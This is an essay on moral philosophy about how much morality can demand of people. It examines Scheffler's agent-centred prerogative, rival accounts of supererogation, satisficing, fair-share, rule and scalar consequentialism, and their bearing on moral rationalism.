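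## Moral theories that give the agent's own interests a place

Someone who wants to preserve the authority of moral requirements while leaving room for the agent's own interests can change her view of what morality requires. She can hold that whether it is wrong not to do something depends partly on how much the agent would have to sacrifice to do it. On this view, Affluent can buy the music lessons without violating a moral requirement.

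### Scheffler's prerogative

The best-known proposal of this kind is in Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994, first published in 1982). He keeps the impartial ranking of outcomes but drops the rule that people must always bring about the best one. Each person may instead give their own interests a certain number of times more weight than other people's, which he calls an *agent-centred prerogative*. Scheffler's formula is hard to interpret, and Kagan offers a clearer one, in which you may do something worse overall as long as others lose no more than M times what you gain, where M is a fixed number.

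Scheffler doesn't say what M should be. If M is 10, Joe may keep his kidney, because Sally's loss of 50 is less than ten times his loss of 10. He would have to give it up if others stood to lose more than 100. If M is 4, he must give it up for Sally alone.

The act you choose has to pass this test against *every* better option. Suppose a month at a relief camp would leave you 100 units worse off and others 500 better off, while a phone call would leave you 1 unit worse off and others 50 better off. With M at 10, you may refuse to go to the camp, since 500 is less than 10 times 100. But the hardship of the camp doesn't excuse doing nothing. You must at least make the call, since 50 is more than 10 times 1.

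Scheffler rejects a simpler arrangement, in which you would have to do as much good as possible half the time and could do anything the other half. This would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and the egoist could spend his half torturing people. Under the prerogative, you can pursue your own projects throughout your life, but not regardless of the consequences. Kagan points out, though, that the formula doesn't restrict what kind of project gets the extra weight, so a sadist may also multiply his pleasure by M. The wider problem is that a prerogative based only on what the agent would have to sacrifice might also excuse people for doing harm.

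Nobody has to use the prerogative. You may always bring about the best outcome, whether you sacrifice your own projects to do so or your project is to do the most good. Scheffler's theory therefore allows for supererogatory acts. He also suggests that people might forfeit the prerogative when they make a promise. You could then break the promise if that would be better overall, but you couldn't give your own convenience extra weight when deciding whether to break it.

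The prerogative may protect more than the agent's interests. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, reads Scheffler as defending a morality of *personal concerns*, which cover whatever the agent naturally wants, including another person's well-being, even to her own detriment. The prerogative needs something like this broader scope to cover the lessons in Affluent's case, since they are for her children.

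### Why the personal point of view should matter

Scheffler arrives at the prerogative by asking what was right in Williams's complaint about integrity. Williams can't just have meant that morality may require people to abandon their projects when things get bad enough, because nearly everyone except an egoist believes that. Scheffler locates the problem in *strict proportion*. Under consequentialism, you may give time to your marriage or your music only in proportion to its value in the impartial ranking, but nobody comes to care about a marriage in that way. Kagan sets out the resulting argument roughly as follows:

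1. People care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impartial value.
2. An adequate morality must take account of this fact about people.
3. One rational way to do so is to let people act on this concern, within limits.
4. So there is a good rationale for a prerogative.

Scheffler concedes that consequentialists can also take account of the personal point of view by counting the special pain of abandoning a project as a harm when they rank outcomes. He claims that the prerogative is a rational response, but not that it is the only one.

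Kagan agrees that we should count the pain people feel when they give up their own projects, but he finds no reason in Scheffler's argument to let them give those projects extra weight. People typically don't act impartially, but it doesn't follow that they needn't. If it did, we would end up with egoism, since many people care about their own projects far more than any modest multiplier M would allow.

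He suggests two ways to fill the gap. Perhaps people can't be required to do what they lack the motivation to do, or perhaps commitments and close relationships are so valuable that morality should leave room for them. Kagan isn't sure that either can be defended. The first has the weakness White found in McElwee's appeal to difficulty, which is that people's motivation depends partly on what they think they must do. A consequentialist will reply to the second that her ranking already counts the value of close relationships.

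Woollard argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that our bodies, time and resources wouldn't really belong to us if we had to hand them over whenever someone else would benefit slightly more. Unlike any appeal to the size of Joe's loss, this argument could explain both why he may keep his kidney and why Sally may not take it by force. But owning the kidney only gives Joe the right to decide what happens to it, and he could still be morally required to give it up. Kagan makes a similar point against David Heyd, who wrote a book on supererogation: it may be unjust for society to impose a sacrifice on you even if you are morally required to make it yourself.

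Cullity argues that a morality without such permissions undermines itself. Suppose it is wrong for you to spend $1,000 on your own pleasures. If you give the money away, the recipients may spend it on theirs, which would presumably be wrong too, and surely nobody can be required to help other people do wrong. Richard Arneson replies that a pleasure can be good even if it was wrong to buy it. The recipients are poorer than you and will get more out of the $1,000, so giving it to them still does more good. This reply seems right, and it makes the view of Cullity's opponents consistent, though still unpleasant.

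### Nine for yourself or ten for a stranger

Suppose you can have nine units of well-being yourself or give ten to a stranger. Consequentialism requires you to give. Most people would say you may do either, but giving is morally better. Scheffler's prerogative yields this result but doesn't explain how your reasons combine to produce it. Philosophers have offered at least four explanations.

#### Weighing two reasons directly

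On the simplest account, you have one reason to promote everyone's good and another to promote your own, and you must act on the stronger. Suppose you can keep nine units of good for yourself or give ten to a stranger, and each unit of your own good gives you ten times as much reason to act as a unit of the stranger's. Your reason to keep the nine then weighs 90 and your reason to give the ten weighs 10, so you are forbidden to make the generous choice.

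Kagan noticed that if reasons that come from your own projects outweigh the reasons to help, as in Thomas Nagel's work, you may refuse to help, but it is hard to explain why you may make the sacrifice. Heyd's view, that the two kinds of reason can't be compared in strength, has the opposite problem. It explains why you may do either, but it implies that you could never be required to help anyone, even if the sacrifice were negligible.

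Parfit's view that the reasons compare only imprecisely falls between the two. If your own good counts somewhere between one and ten times as much as a stranger's, your reason to keep the nine weighs between 9 and 90, and you may do either. The Stanford entry asks whether our freedom to choose can depend on this imprecision. If the correct figure were exactly ten, would we have to conclude that nobody was free to be generous except when the two sides balanced?

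#### Portmore's two stages

In 2003 Portmore proposed weighing your reasons twice. You first weigh all of them to find what you ought to do, all things considered, and then weigh the moral reasons alone. Morally, you may do what either weighing supports. In this case, all your reasons together favour keeping the nine and the moral reasons alone favour giving the ten, so both are morally permissible.

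The generous act is still a mistake on this view, because you have decisive reason not to give even though you are morally permitted to. The same is true of every supererogatory act, since you are morally permitted to do less than the morally best act only when all your reasons, taken together, support doing less. Betsy Postow pointed this out, and Portmore later gave up the view. The Stanford entry adds that counting one set of reasons twice looks like a device for getting the right answers.

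#### Harman's permissible mistakes

In *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes*, Harman (2015) defines a *moral mistake* as something you ought not to do, all things considered, because of moral reasons. She thinks some moral mistakes aren't wrong, though philosophers usually assume they all are.

Harman's main example is Amanda, a philosophy professor with a two-year-old who will wake her early. At 11pm a struggling student sends her a third draft of a paper due at noon the next day. If he fails the class, he will lose his scholarship and have to leave. Amanda has already commented on two drafts and isn't obliged to read another, but it would take only half an hour. Harman thinks it could be true that Amanda *should* read it. If Amanda went to bed instead, she could fairly be criticized for responding badly to a moral reason, but she wouldn't have done anything wrong, and the student would have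 no grounds to resent her.

The Stanford entry takes this to mean that keeping the nine is a mistake, though a permissible one. But Harman thinks that either the selfish or the generous act can be a mistake, and that in some cases neither is. In another of her examples, Brenda has worked for years towards her dream job when she learns that an acquaintance, Rose, has applied for it too. Rose has a family to support and would gain more from the job. It would be supererogatory for Brenda to withdraw, but Harman thinks she shouldn't, given how much the job matters to her.

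Harman accepts moral rationalism, so her view doesn't reduce morality's authority. It allows a milder criticism of Affluent, who perhaps should have sent the money to the aid agency even though she did nothing wrong by keeping it. Many people seem to feel something like this about their own spending.

But if the student's need outweighs Amanda's tiredness, she should help the student. Her tiredness still makes it permissible to go to bed, so it must do so without outweighing the student's need.

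#### A permission with a weight

Joshua Gert has argued that reasons have two kinds of strength, one for justifying an act and one for requiring it. Harman illustrates this with a mother who could thrill her daughter by baking cupcakes. The daughter's pleasure could make it reasonable for the mother to bake, even if she dislikes baking, without making it at all unreasonable not to.

Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert similarly hold that you have both a duty to promote the good and a permission to promote your own good, each with a weight. A weightier duty can outweigh stronger opposing considerations to make an act required, and a weightier permission can do the same to make an act permitted. Suppose you can keep nine units of good for yourself or give ten to others. If your permission counts ten times as much per unit as your duty, the permission to keep the nine weighs 90 and the duty to give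 the ten weighs 10, so you may keep the nine. But you don't have to use a permission, so you may also give the ten.

This gives the verdict most people want, with precise weights. If you may prefer one unit for yourself to ten for a stranger, you may also prefer it to nine or eight. Hurka wrote the Stanford entry, so he is a party to the dispute when he criticizes the other accounts there, but he also acknowledges what his own view leaves out. If your interests generate only permissions, you have no *personal* reason to look after yourself. You ought to go to the dentist only because your teeth are part of the general good, so skipping the appointment would be immoral, when it seems merely foolish.

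### Giving up ten so that someone else gains nine

Now suppose that you can either take ten units of benefit for yourself or let a stranger have nine. Giving the benefit away makes things worse overall, but many people think you may still do it, as when someone gives up a better seat at the theatre to a person who will enjoy it slightly less.

| Account | Nine for you or ten for a stranger | Ten for you or nine for a stranger |
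|---|---|---|
| Direct weighing, with precise weights | You must keep the nine | You must keep the ten |
| Portmore in 2003 | You may do either morally, but giving is a mistake | You may do either morally, but giving is a mistake |
| Harman | You may do either morally, and either could be a mistake | You may do either morally, but giving may well be a mistake |
| Hurka and Shubert | You may do either, and neither is a mistake | You may give only if you have a further permission to neglect your own good |

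Direct weighing does badly here because both reasons favour keeping the ten. Making the weights imprecise helps only if your own good might count for *less* than a stranger's. If it counts between one and ten times as much, your reason to keep the ten weighs at least 10, which is more than 9.

Portmore and Harman can permit the sacrifice because they take moral reasons to concern only other people's good, so no moral reason counts against giving the nine. Harman gives the realistic example of Betsy, who has a mild headache with about a one-in-three chance of becoming a terrible migraine unless she lies down. A six-year-old neighbour asks to sing her a song, and he won't be very upset if she refuses. Listening would be supererogatory, but she should lie down. This is persuasive about Betsy, though some philosophers deny that your own good is morally irrelevant.

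Hurka and Shubert's theory needs a second permission, to give your own good somewhat *less* weight than other people's. This permission is easy to add but harder to explain. If people have permissions because they naturally care more about their own good, as Scheffler holds, that doesn't yet explain why they may care less about it. Bennett's broader reading helps when you badly want the other person to have the nine units, but not obviously when you give up your seat out of politeness.

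### Plans for a whole life

Portmore later revised his theory so that generous acts would no longer have to be mistakes. He now applies the standards of reason first to plans, which can cover a whole life, and then to single acts. An act is rationally permissible if it belongs to a rationally permissible plan. He thinks moral and non-moral reasons, taken as a whole, have roughly equal weight, so the best plans strike a reasonable balance between helping others and looking after yourself.

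Suppose you can volunteer at the food bank today or relax. In one good plan, you volunteer today and relax tomorrow, and in another you do the reverse. You may therefore do either today, and neither choice is irrational. People often think about their week this way, feeling that a Tuesday evening on the sofa is fine because they helped on Monday or will help on Wednesday.

It doesn't work for sacrifices that leave no time to restore the balance. Suppose a woman runs into a burning house to save two strangers and dies. Her reasons, taken together, favour the plans in which she stays outside and lives for another forty years, so it was irrational of her to go in. Portmore accepts this and thinks he needs to show only that *most* supererogatory acts are rational. I doubt many people who admire her will be satisfied. We can tell Betsy that risking a migraine for a song would be kind but silly,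 but it is much harder to say that of someone who died saving two people.

The theory has the same implication for Harriet Tubman if her life contained too little self-interest to count as balanced. The Stanford entry describes this as especially puzzling because the theory would forbid a saint's life even though nearly every act in it would be rational by itself, since she could always have made up for it later. This seems less of a problem than the burning house, because choices that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. For example, you may be able to afford any one restaurant meal even though eating out every night would ruin you.

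Someone might also relax every night while always planning to volunteer tomorrow. Portmore deals with this problem by adding a duty to make other people's good one of your important ends in the life you actually lead. The entry calls this awkward because the rest of the theory concerns lives you merely could lead.

### A row of ponds

So far each choice has been considered separately, but people can give to charity repeatedly. Several philosophers have imagined walking past a long row of ponds with a child drowning in each. Suppose you lose 1 unit with each rescue and the child gains 100, and you must help whenever the child's gain is more than ten times your loss.

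You must save the first child, because the child's possible loss of 100 is greater than your weighted loss of 10. The same is true for the second child and the hundredth. By then you have lost 100 units, as much as each child stood to lose, and you must still go on. Considering all the rescues together doesn't change this, because over a hundred rescues you lose 100 and the children gain 10,000, which is still a hundred to one. If you grew tired and the rescues became harder, you could eventually stop, but only when a single rescue would make you lose 10 or more.

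A limit on the total sacrifice morality can require over a lifetime would excuse far too much. If the limit is 30 units and saving each child from drowning in a pond takes one unit, you may stop after thirty children. You may then let the thirty-first drown even if you only have to throw in a lifebelt that is lying at your feet, a sacrifice of a tenth of a unit.

The philosopher Theron Pummer proposes that the required ratio of benefit to cost should rise with the total you have sacrificed. Suppose it starts at ten to one and goes up by three for every unit you have lost. After thirty ordinary rescues, at one unit each, it has reached a hundred to one. The next child's benefit does not exceed a hundred times your cost, so you may stop. But if you only have to throw the lifebelt, the benefit is a thousand times the cost, and you must throw it.

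| | Fixed ratio of 10 | Lifetime limit of 30 | Rising ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pond, rescue costs 1 | Must save | Must save | Must save |
| Thirty-first pond, rescue costs 1 | Must save | May stop | May stop |
| Thirty-first pond, rescue costs 0.1 | Must save | May stop | Must save |

By the same idea, past selfishness can increase what morality requires of you now. The Stanford entry imagines someone who has repeatedly and wrongly failed to help, and who can now give others a benefit nine times as large as his own sacrifice. He may be required to help even though another person might be free to decline. This might be why some people feel at retirement that it is time to give something back.

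The rising ratio is the most attractive of the three rules, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. The entry says that however much you have already sacrificed, you must still save a life if doing so would only dirty your clothes, so the ratio can't rise forever. Suppose it stops at 500. In a row of ponds where each rescue costs a tenth of a unit, the benefit is always a thousand times the cost, so you can never stop, and after a thousand ponds you have again lost 100 units. If the ratio does rise forever, you are eventually permitted to let a child drown to keep your sleeves dry. A defender has to accept one of these results. The first seems better to me, since it arises only after a very long row of very easy rescues.

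A ratio can also rise with the size of a single sacrifice. Mulgan (1997), in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, criticises Scheffler's prerogative and sketches a replacement in which the weight of a sacrifice isn't simply proportional to its size. In the Stanford entry's example, you might have to accept a headache to spare others something more than five times as bad, but give up your legs or your life only if the benefit were more than twenty or thirty times as great. Perhaps nobody could ever be required to accept being tortured to death. Scheffler had left open whether some sacrifices are too great to require, whatever is at stake.

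This helps with a standard worry about M, that no single number gives plausible answers in every case. But it makes it harder to defend the common belief that you needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose again that the life is worth 500 times as much as the money is to you. If smaller sacrifices have lower ratios, you must pay unless you have already given a great deal. Affluent already gives significant sums, so she may have a case for the music lessons, but someone who has never given anything does not.

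### Whether morality is modest about moral reasons

On nearly all these theories, moral reasons alone don't settle what morality requires. Schafer (2015), in *The Modesty of the Moral Point of View*, thinks we should expect this of a good moral theory. He calls a method of evaluating things *modest* if, by its own standards, people would do better to trust some other method when deciding what to do.

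Many consequentialists already believe that people do more good when they give extra weight to their families and their own projects in deciding what to do. If they are right, a consequentialist's method is modest. Schafer thinks a Kantian would reach a similar conclusion. If we evaluate acts by how well people could justify them to everyone, a general policy that leaves each person some leeway is easier to justify than one that applies that test to every choice.

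He therefore distinguishes *moral reasons*, which are the ones the original method takes into account, from *morally relevant reasons*. The latter also include the personal considerations that people should weigh, by the method's own standards, when they decide. You are morally required to do something only if the morally relevant reasons decisively support it. Your love of music can make it permissible to go to a concert without being a moral reason to go.

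This resembles Railton's defence of Juan, who visits his wife with money that could have paid for a well. But Railton says that Juan acts wrongly, though from an excellent character. On the version of consequentialism that Schafer describes, Juan does nothing wrong if he decides in the way that has the best results overall, and he does not need to believe anything false about morality. Critics often call consequentialism *self-effacing*, meaning that by its own standards people would do better to reject it. Schafer replies that this follows only if we assume that moral reasons always override others. Juan can believe the whole theory and act on it, because the theory itself gives his marriage a place in his decisions.

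Schafer uses modesty to argue against what I have been calling strong overridingness:

1. Moral reasons always override other reasons only if they do so from the moral point of view.
2. From the moral point of view, they don't.
3. So moral reasons don't always override other reasons.

Schafer thinks his view improves on Wolf's argument about moral saints. Wolf appeals to an ideal of personal perfection, and a stern moralist can reply that the ideal is mistaken. He thinks it also improves on Nagel's suggestion that morality should moderate its demands because people are too weak to meet stricter ones, which makes the moderation sound like a regrettable compromise. If Schafer is right, people who let moral reasons crowd out all others are making a mistake by moral standards too.

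Someone can accept the argument and still hold that moral *verdicts* are always overriding, so that nobody ever has sufficient reason to do what is morally wrong. Schafer allows that the moral point of view might determine how much weight every reason deserves, including reasons of self-interest, and he reads Kant this way.

The second premise is the doubtful one, at least for a consequentialist. If people do more good by giving their own interests extra weight, it doesn't follow that their interests deserve it. A nervous climber may climb better if she believes that her rope could hold a car, but her belief doesn't make the rope stronger. The premise is easier for a Kantian to defend, because on her view a policy may be right to follow because people can justify it to one another. The consequentialist has to tell the villagers that Juan was right to visit his wife, even though he knowingly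 did less good that week, because people who decide as he does generally do more good.

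## Versions of consequentialism that lower or drop the requirement

Some consequentialists try to make room for choices like Juan's without giving anyone's own interests extra weight. They keep the impartial ranking of outcomes but lower the amount of good that people must do, or stop saying that people must do any particular amount. Two cases help to test these changes:

- *Two buttons.* One button saves two people and another saves three. You have time to press only one, and neither takes any effort.
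- *Burning building.* A fire has trapped six strangers whom nobody else can reach. You can get them all out, but you will die.

Most people think that you must press the button that saves three, and that you may stay out of the building.

| Theory | Two buttons | Burning building |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | You must save three | You must go in |
| Satisficing, with a two-thirds threshold | You may save only two | You must go in |
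| Murphy's fair-share principle | You must save three | You must go in |
| Rule-consequentialism | You must save three | You may probably stay out |
| Scalar consequentialism | Saving three is better, but there is no "must" | Going in is better, but there is no "must" |

### Doing enough good

A *satisficing* consequentialist holds that people must do enough good, which may be less than the most they can do. On one version, enough is two thirds of the largest improvement you could make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this ignores how much you would have to sacrifice, so it is sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. If one button would save two people and another would save those two and a third, you may press the first and let the third person die for no reason. But if you could rescue six people from a burning building only by dying yourself, you must go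 in, because staying out does none of the good you could have done. You could stop after rescuing five, for a net gain of four lives out of a possible five, but you would still die.

Choosing a lower fraction doesn't help. If a quarter were enough, you would still have to go into the building, and you would be allowed to save only one person when pressing another button would save four.

A satisficer can improve the theory by letting the threshold depend on the size of the sacrifice. McElwee (2022) suggests in *Right and Wrong* setting it where a typical person would deserve blame for doing less. Someone who lets a person die for no reason deserves blame, but someone who stays out of a fire that would kill her doesn't, so this version matches what most people think about both cases. It doesn't settle whether a well-off person must give 8% or 10% of her income. McElwee doesn't think this matters,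 because giving half is clearly enough and giving a pittance is clearly too little.

The improvement comes from counting what the agent would lose, which is the main reason she doesn't deserve blame. This makes the view very similar to an agent-centred permission, and its defenders have to answer Sobel's question about why her death should matter more here than the deaths of six other people.

### Doing your fair share

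Murphy thinks you only have to do as much good as you would have to if everyone else did their part. If $200 from each rich person would be enough, Affluent may stop at $200, however little other people give. His main concern is fairness. He thinks your duty shouldn't grow because other people neglect theirs.

The principle makes no difference in the two test cases. Nobody else can help, so your share is all of the help needed, and the principle still requires you to save the three and to die for the six.

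Murphy's principle may require too little of you when other people could help but refuse. Suppose you and another bystander could save someone's life for $20, and the other bystander refuses to pay his $10 share. Murphy's principle permits you to let the person die rather than pay the extra $10. Having to pay the bystander's share is unfair to you, but he is responsible for that, not the person who is dying. You could also ask him for the money afterwards. Murphy's principle is more attractive when thousands of people refuse and you would have to spend your life making up for them, but then the size of your sacrifice seems to matter as well as its unfairness.

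### Following the best rules

Rule-consequentialists judge an act by rules rather than by its own consequences. In Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would do the most good if about 90% of people accepted it. Accepting a code includes wanting to follow it and disapproving of those who don't. Getting people to accept a code takes effort, which Hooker counts against the code.

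In rule consequentialism, the difficulty of teaching demanding rules is supposed to keep the best code moderate. People can easily be taught to save lives when this involves no sacrifice, so the best code will require it. Teaching ordinary people to die for strangers would be much harder, and many would never accept the rule, so a code without it might do more good overall.

Hooker also includes a rule that people should prevent disasters, because in the real world many people ignore the code. This rule could make the theory very demanding again, so he limits the total sacrifice it can require of a person over time. But in the case of the row of ponds, if you have already sacrificed as much as the rule can require, it isn't clear why you must still throw a lifebelt to the next child.

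Tim Mulgan's version is similar, but he asks which moral outlook would be best to teach the next generation, so he doesn't count the burden of changing the minds of people who already have other moral beliefs. He still expects the best outlook to be fairly moderate, since there are limits to what children can learn.

Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, doubts that these devices work. People have learned to accept extremely demanding codes, including ones that required suicide attacks, and it isn't clear that teaching these codes took much effort beyond starting early. If we could easily raise children to die for six strangers, the best code might require it.

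A demanding code might also do more good even if people often broke it. Suppose a strict code requires people to give $1,000 a year and they obey it 30% of the time, while a lenient one requires $200 and they obey it 80% of the time. The strict code raises an average of $300 per person, and the lenient one $160. Hooker could answer that the strict code would take more effort to teach, but he would have to show that the extra effort outweighed the extra $140.

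Sauchelli also argues that Mulgan's own aims make his theory demanding. Mulgan wants the best outlook to be one we could justify to people in a "broken future", in which climate change, for example, has made food and water scarce. It is hard to imagine justifying our luxuries to them.

The most serious objection is that rule-consequentialists give the wrong explanation even when they reach a plausible verdict. Sauchelli imagines someone who spends fifteen minutes counting the blades of grass on his lawn when he could be helping his community. If this is permissible, it can hardly be because teaching people not to do it would be too burdensome. Likewise, if you may stay out of the burning building, the obvious reason is that you would die, and the burden of teaching people to go in seems irrelevant.

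Sauchelli considers a repair that appeals to human nature. Evolution has given most people a strong instinct for self-preservation and some partiality towards those they love. If a rule is hard to teach because it conflicts with these traits, that difficulty is evidence of what living by the rule would be like. But some people are naturally violent, and a moral code shouldn't be more lenient towards them because they find restraint hard to learn. So we would still need to decide which natural traits morality should make allowances for.

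Sauchelli concludes that these theories may remain fairly demanding, at least for people alive now, but doesn't regard this as a serious fault, because a morality that let us keep our luxuries could impose much greater losses on future generations. This is Sobel's point about Sally, applied to people who don't exist yet. It is a good reply to someone who objects to giving up luxuries, but a less persuasive reason to walk into a fire.

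### Better and worse without right and wrong

In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Norcross (2006) proposes that consequentialists stop claiming that morality makes demands. On his *scalar* view, the basic moral facts about your options are how much better or worse each is than the others. You have more moral reason to do the better act, but there is no further fact that you must do it. Going into the burning building would be much better than staying out, but staying out wouldn't violate any moral requirement.

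Norcross argues that a line between right and wrong shouldn't matter to a utilitarian. Suppose Smith and Jones each have a duty to give at least $10,000 to charity. Smith is deciding between $9,000 and $10,000, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000. You have time to persuade only one of them to give the larger sum. If you persuade Smith, he will do his duty, whereas Jones will do wrong either way. But persuading Jones will raise an extra $1,001, while persuading Smith will raise an extra $1,000, so a utilitarian should talk to Jones.

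Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, replies that this shows only what should matter to *you* when you decide whom to persuade. Smith himself still has to decide what to do, and he should care whether he is doing his duty. For Kagan, calling an act a duty means that the moral reasons for it are decisive, so Smith would make a moral mistake if he didn't do it.

Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, answers with a case about your own acts. You wake up with a hangover and remember making two decisions yesterday. In one, a friend talked you into a better option than you had planned, but you can't remember which. If it was the first decision, you did the best act available and produced an extra 10 units of happiness. If it was the second, you did only the second-best act but produced an extra 11. A utilitarian should hope it was the second, even though she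 would then have done the right thing in neither decision.

This is a good argument against valuing a clean moral record for its own sake, but it doesn't show that the line between right and wrong has no use. On McElwee's view, for example, we can use the line to tell when someone deserves blame, and we may want to know that even if it makes no difference to how much good they did.

#### Whether the scalar view leaves out too much

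The scalar view avoids the demandingness objection in the burning building case but has trouble with the button case. If someone presses neither button and lets three people die, most of us want to say that he did something he was not allowed to do. The scalar consequentialist can say only that he could have done something far better.

A ranking of actions is still guidance. McElwee compares it to a consumer magazine that ranks all the cars, which is useful to readers who can't afford the best one. Similarly, someone who won't go into a burning building may want to know what else she could do for the people inside. But McElwee thinks a ranking lacks the force of "you *must*". When we tell someone that he must save a life, we imply that he will deserve anger if he doesn't and has no excuse.

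Norcross replies that calling an act immoral is already a severe criticism. Some moral reasons are so much stronger than the reasons against them that they feel like commands. He also thinks scalar consequentialists can blame people, for instance for callous indifference to suffering, if the practice of blaming does enough good. This would probably let them blame the man who ignored the buttons but not the woman who couldn't face the fire.

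This is open to Mulgan's objection that useful blame isn't always deserved. Norcross himself says it would be absurd to conclude that someone who has always done as much good as she could has acted wrongly just because punishing her as a scapegoat would be useful. As McElwee argues, it would be just as absurd to conclude that she deserves blame.

#### Bringing "must" back

In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Norcross keeps the word "right" but proposes that its meaning depends on the conversation, just as a man of six feet three is tall in most conversations but not in one about basketball players. In most conversations we take danger and sacrifice into account, so it is true to say "You may stay out of the burning building." But among committed maximizers, it could be true to say "You must go in." Kagan points out that anyone convinced by the demandingness objection should object to this implication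 too.

In *A Defense of Scalar Utilitarianism*, Tobia suggests that a scalar view could include comparative demands, such as "Don't save two people when you can save three." If you save two when you could have saved nobody, you meet one demand and break another, so you deserve some praise and some blame, which fits the button case well. But the view would also demand that you not stay out of the burning building when you could go in, and you can meet every demand only by doing the most good you can. Tobia accepts that this would be very taxing.

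### What is left of moral rationalism

If nobody is ever morally required to do anything, moral rationalism is only vacuously true, because there are no moral requirements for it to apply to. It also can't be used to refute the scalar view as Stroud and Portmore use it against ordinary consequentialism, because their argument depends on the claim that we are required to do what is best, which the scalar view rejects.

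Scalar consequentialism still leaves open whether moral reasons override other reasons. Suppose Juan is deciding whether to visit his wife, Linda, or pay for the well. A scalar consequentialist can tell him that paying for the well would be better, and by how much. That gives him a moral reason to pay for it, but he still has to weigh that reason against his reasons for visiting Linda. Norcross says that a moral theory can't settle how much weight each of us gives to moral reasons compared with prudential or aesthetic ones. On this view, morality gives Juan some of his reasons, and the only verdict about what he should do is the one he reaches after weighing all of them.

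Scalar consequentialism could still be extremely demanding if strong overridingness is true, meaning that any moral reason defeats any non-moral reason. You would then have decisive reason to go into the burning building, even though it wouldn't be wrong to stay out. Scalar consequentialists who want to leave people some freedom must therefore reject strong overridingness as well as moral requirements.

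If scalar consequentialists also accept Norcross's view that the standard for calling an act "right" varies with the conversation, some claims about what morality requires can be true. Moral rationalism, the view that we always have decisive reason to do what morality requires, may then be false. In a conversation among maximizers, it could be true that you "must" go into the burning building. If your wish to live gives you sufficient reason to stay out, you would then lack decisive reason to do what morality requires in that conversation. To avoid this result, scalar consequentialists would have to say that what counts as a decisive reason also changes with the conversation, which would be little help to someone deciding whether to go in.

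### Whether these views really demand less

Case argues that satisficing and scalar consequentialism are not inherently less demanding than the ordinary maximizing kind. On his account, a theory is demanding if it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. Like Hurley, he finds it strange to worry about requirements that give nobody much reason to act. He compares such requirements to a useless old law that nobody enforces.

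His argument about the scalar view is as follows:

1. Scalar consequentialism gives us as much reason not to murder for profit as maximizing consequentialism does.
2. Maximizing consequentialism gives us decisive reason not to murder for profit.
3. So scalar consequentialism also gives us decisive reason not to murder for profit.
4. It gives us the same reason to donate all our disposable income to famine relief.
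5. So it gives us decisive reason to donate all our disposable income.

Norcross cannot easily reject the first premise, because he says that the badness of an outcome gives us as much reason to avoid it as the wrongness of causing it would. The same argument applies to satisficing. A satisficer may permit you to keep your money, but if she ranks your options as a maximizer does, she should recognise reasons to give it away that are as strong as those the maximizer recognises.

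A scalar consequentialist can resist the last step. Suppose the moral reasons against the murder and in favour of the donation each have a weight of 100. If the profit from the murder gives you a reason of weight 20 to commit it, you have decisive reason not to. But if losing all your disposable income gives you a reason of weight 150 not to donate, you don't have decisive reason to donate. The conclusion follows only if moral reasons override the reasons on the other side.

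Case anticipates part of this reply. He agrees that scalar consequentialists can avoid the conclusion by denying that morality is overriding, but points out that maximizers can too. If the two theories include the same reasons with the same weights, they have the same implications for what you should do, all things considered.

Moral rationalism is the view that moral requirements always override other reasons. If it is true, a maximizing consequentialist must say that you have decisive reason to donate, because she thinks you are morally required to. A scalar consequentialist doesn't believe in the requirement, so she can accept moral rationalism and still leave open whether your reasons to donate outweigh your reasons not to.

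A scalar consequentialist can also say that requirements are burdensome because other people may blame us for breaking them. Case replies that a maximizer needn't think every wrong act deserves blame. He also imagines two theories that give Sam the same total reason to do something, though only one implies that Sam deserves blame if he doesn't. If avoiding blame gives Sam an extra reason to act, that theory must give him fewer reasons of other kinds to keep the totals equal. Case doubts that we would then find either theory more demanding than the other.

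But people seem to care about blame separately from what they have most reason to do. If Affluent learned that she had sufficient reason to buy the music lessons, she might still want to know whether the people her money could have helped would be right to resent her for it.
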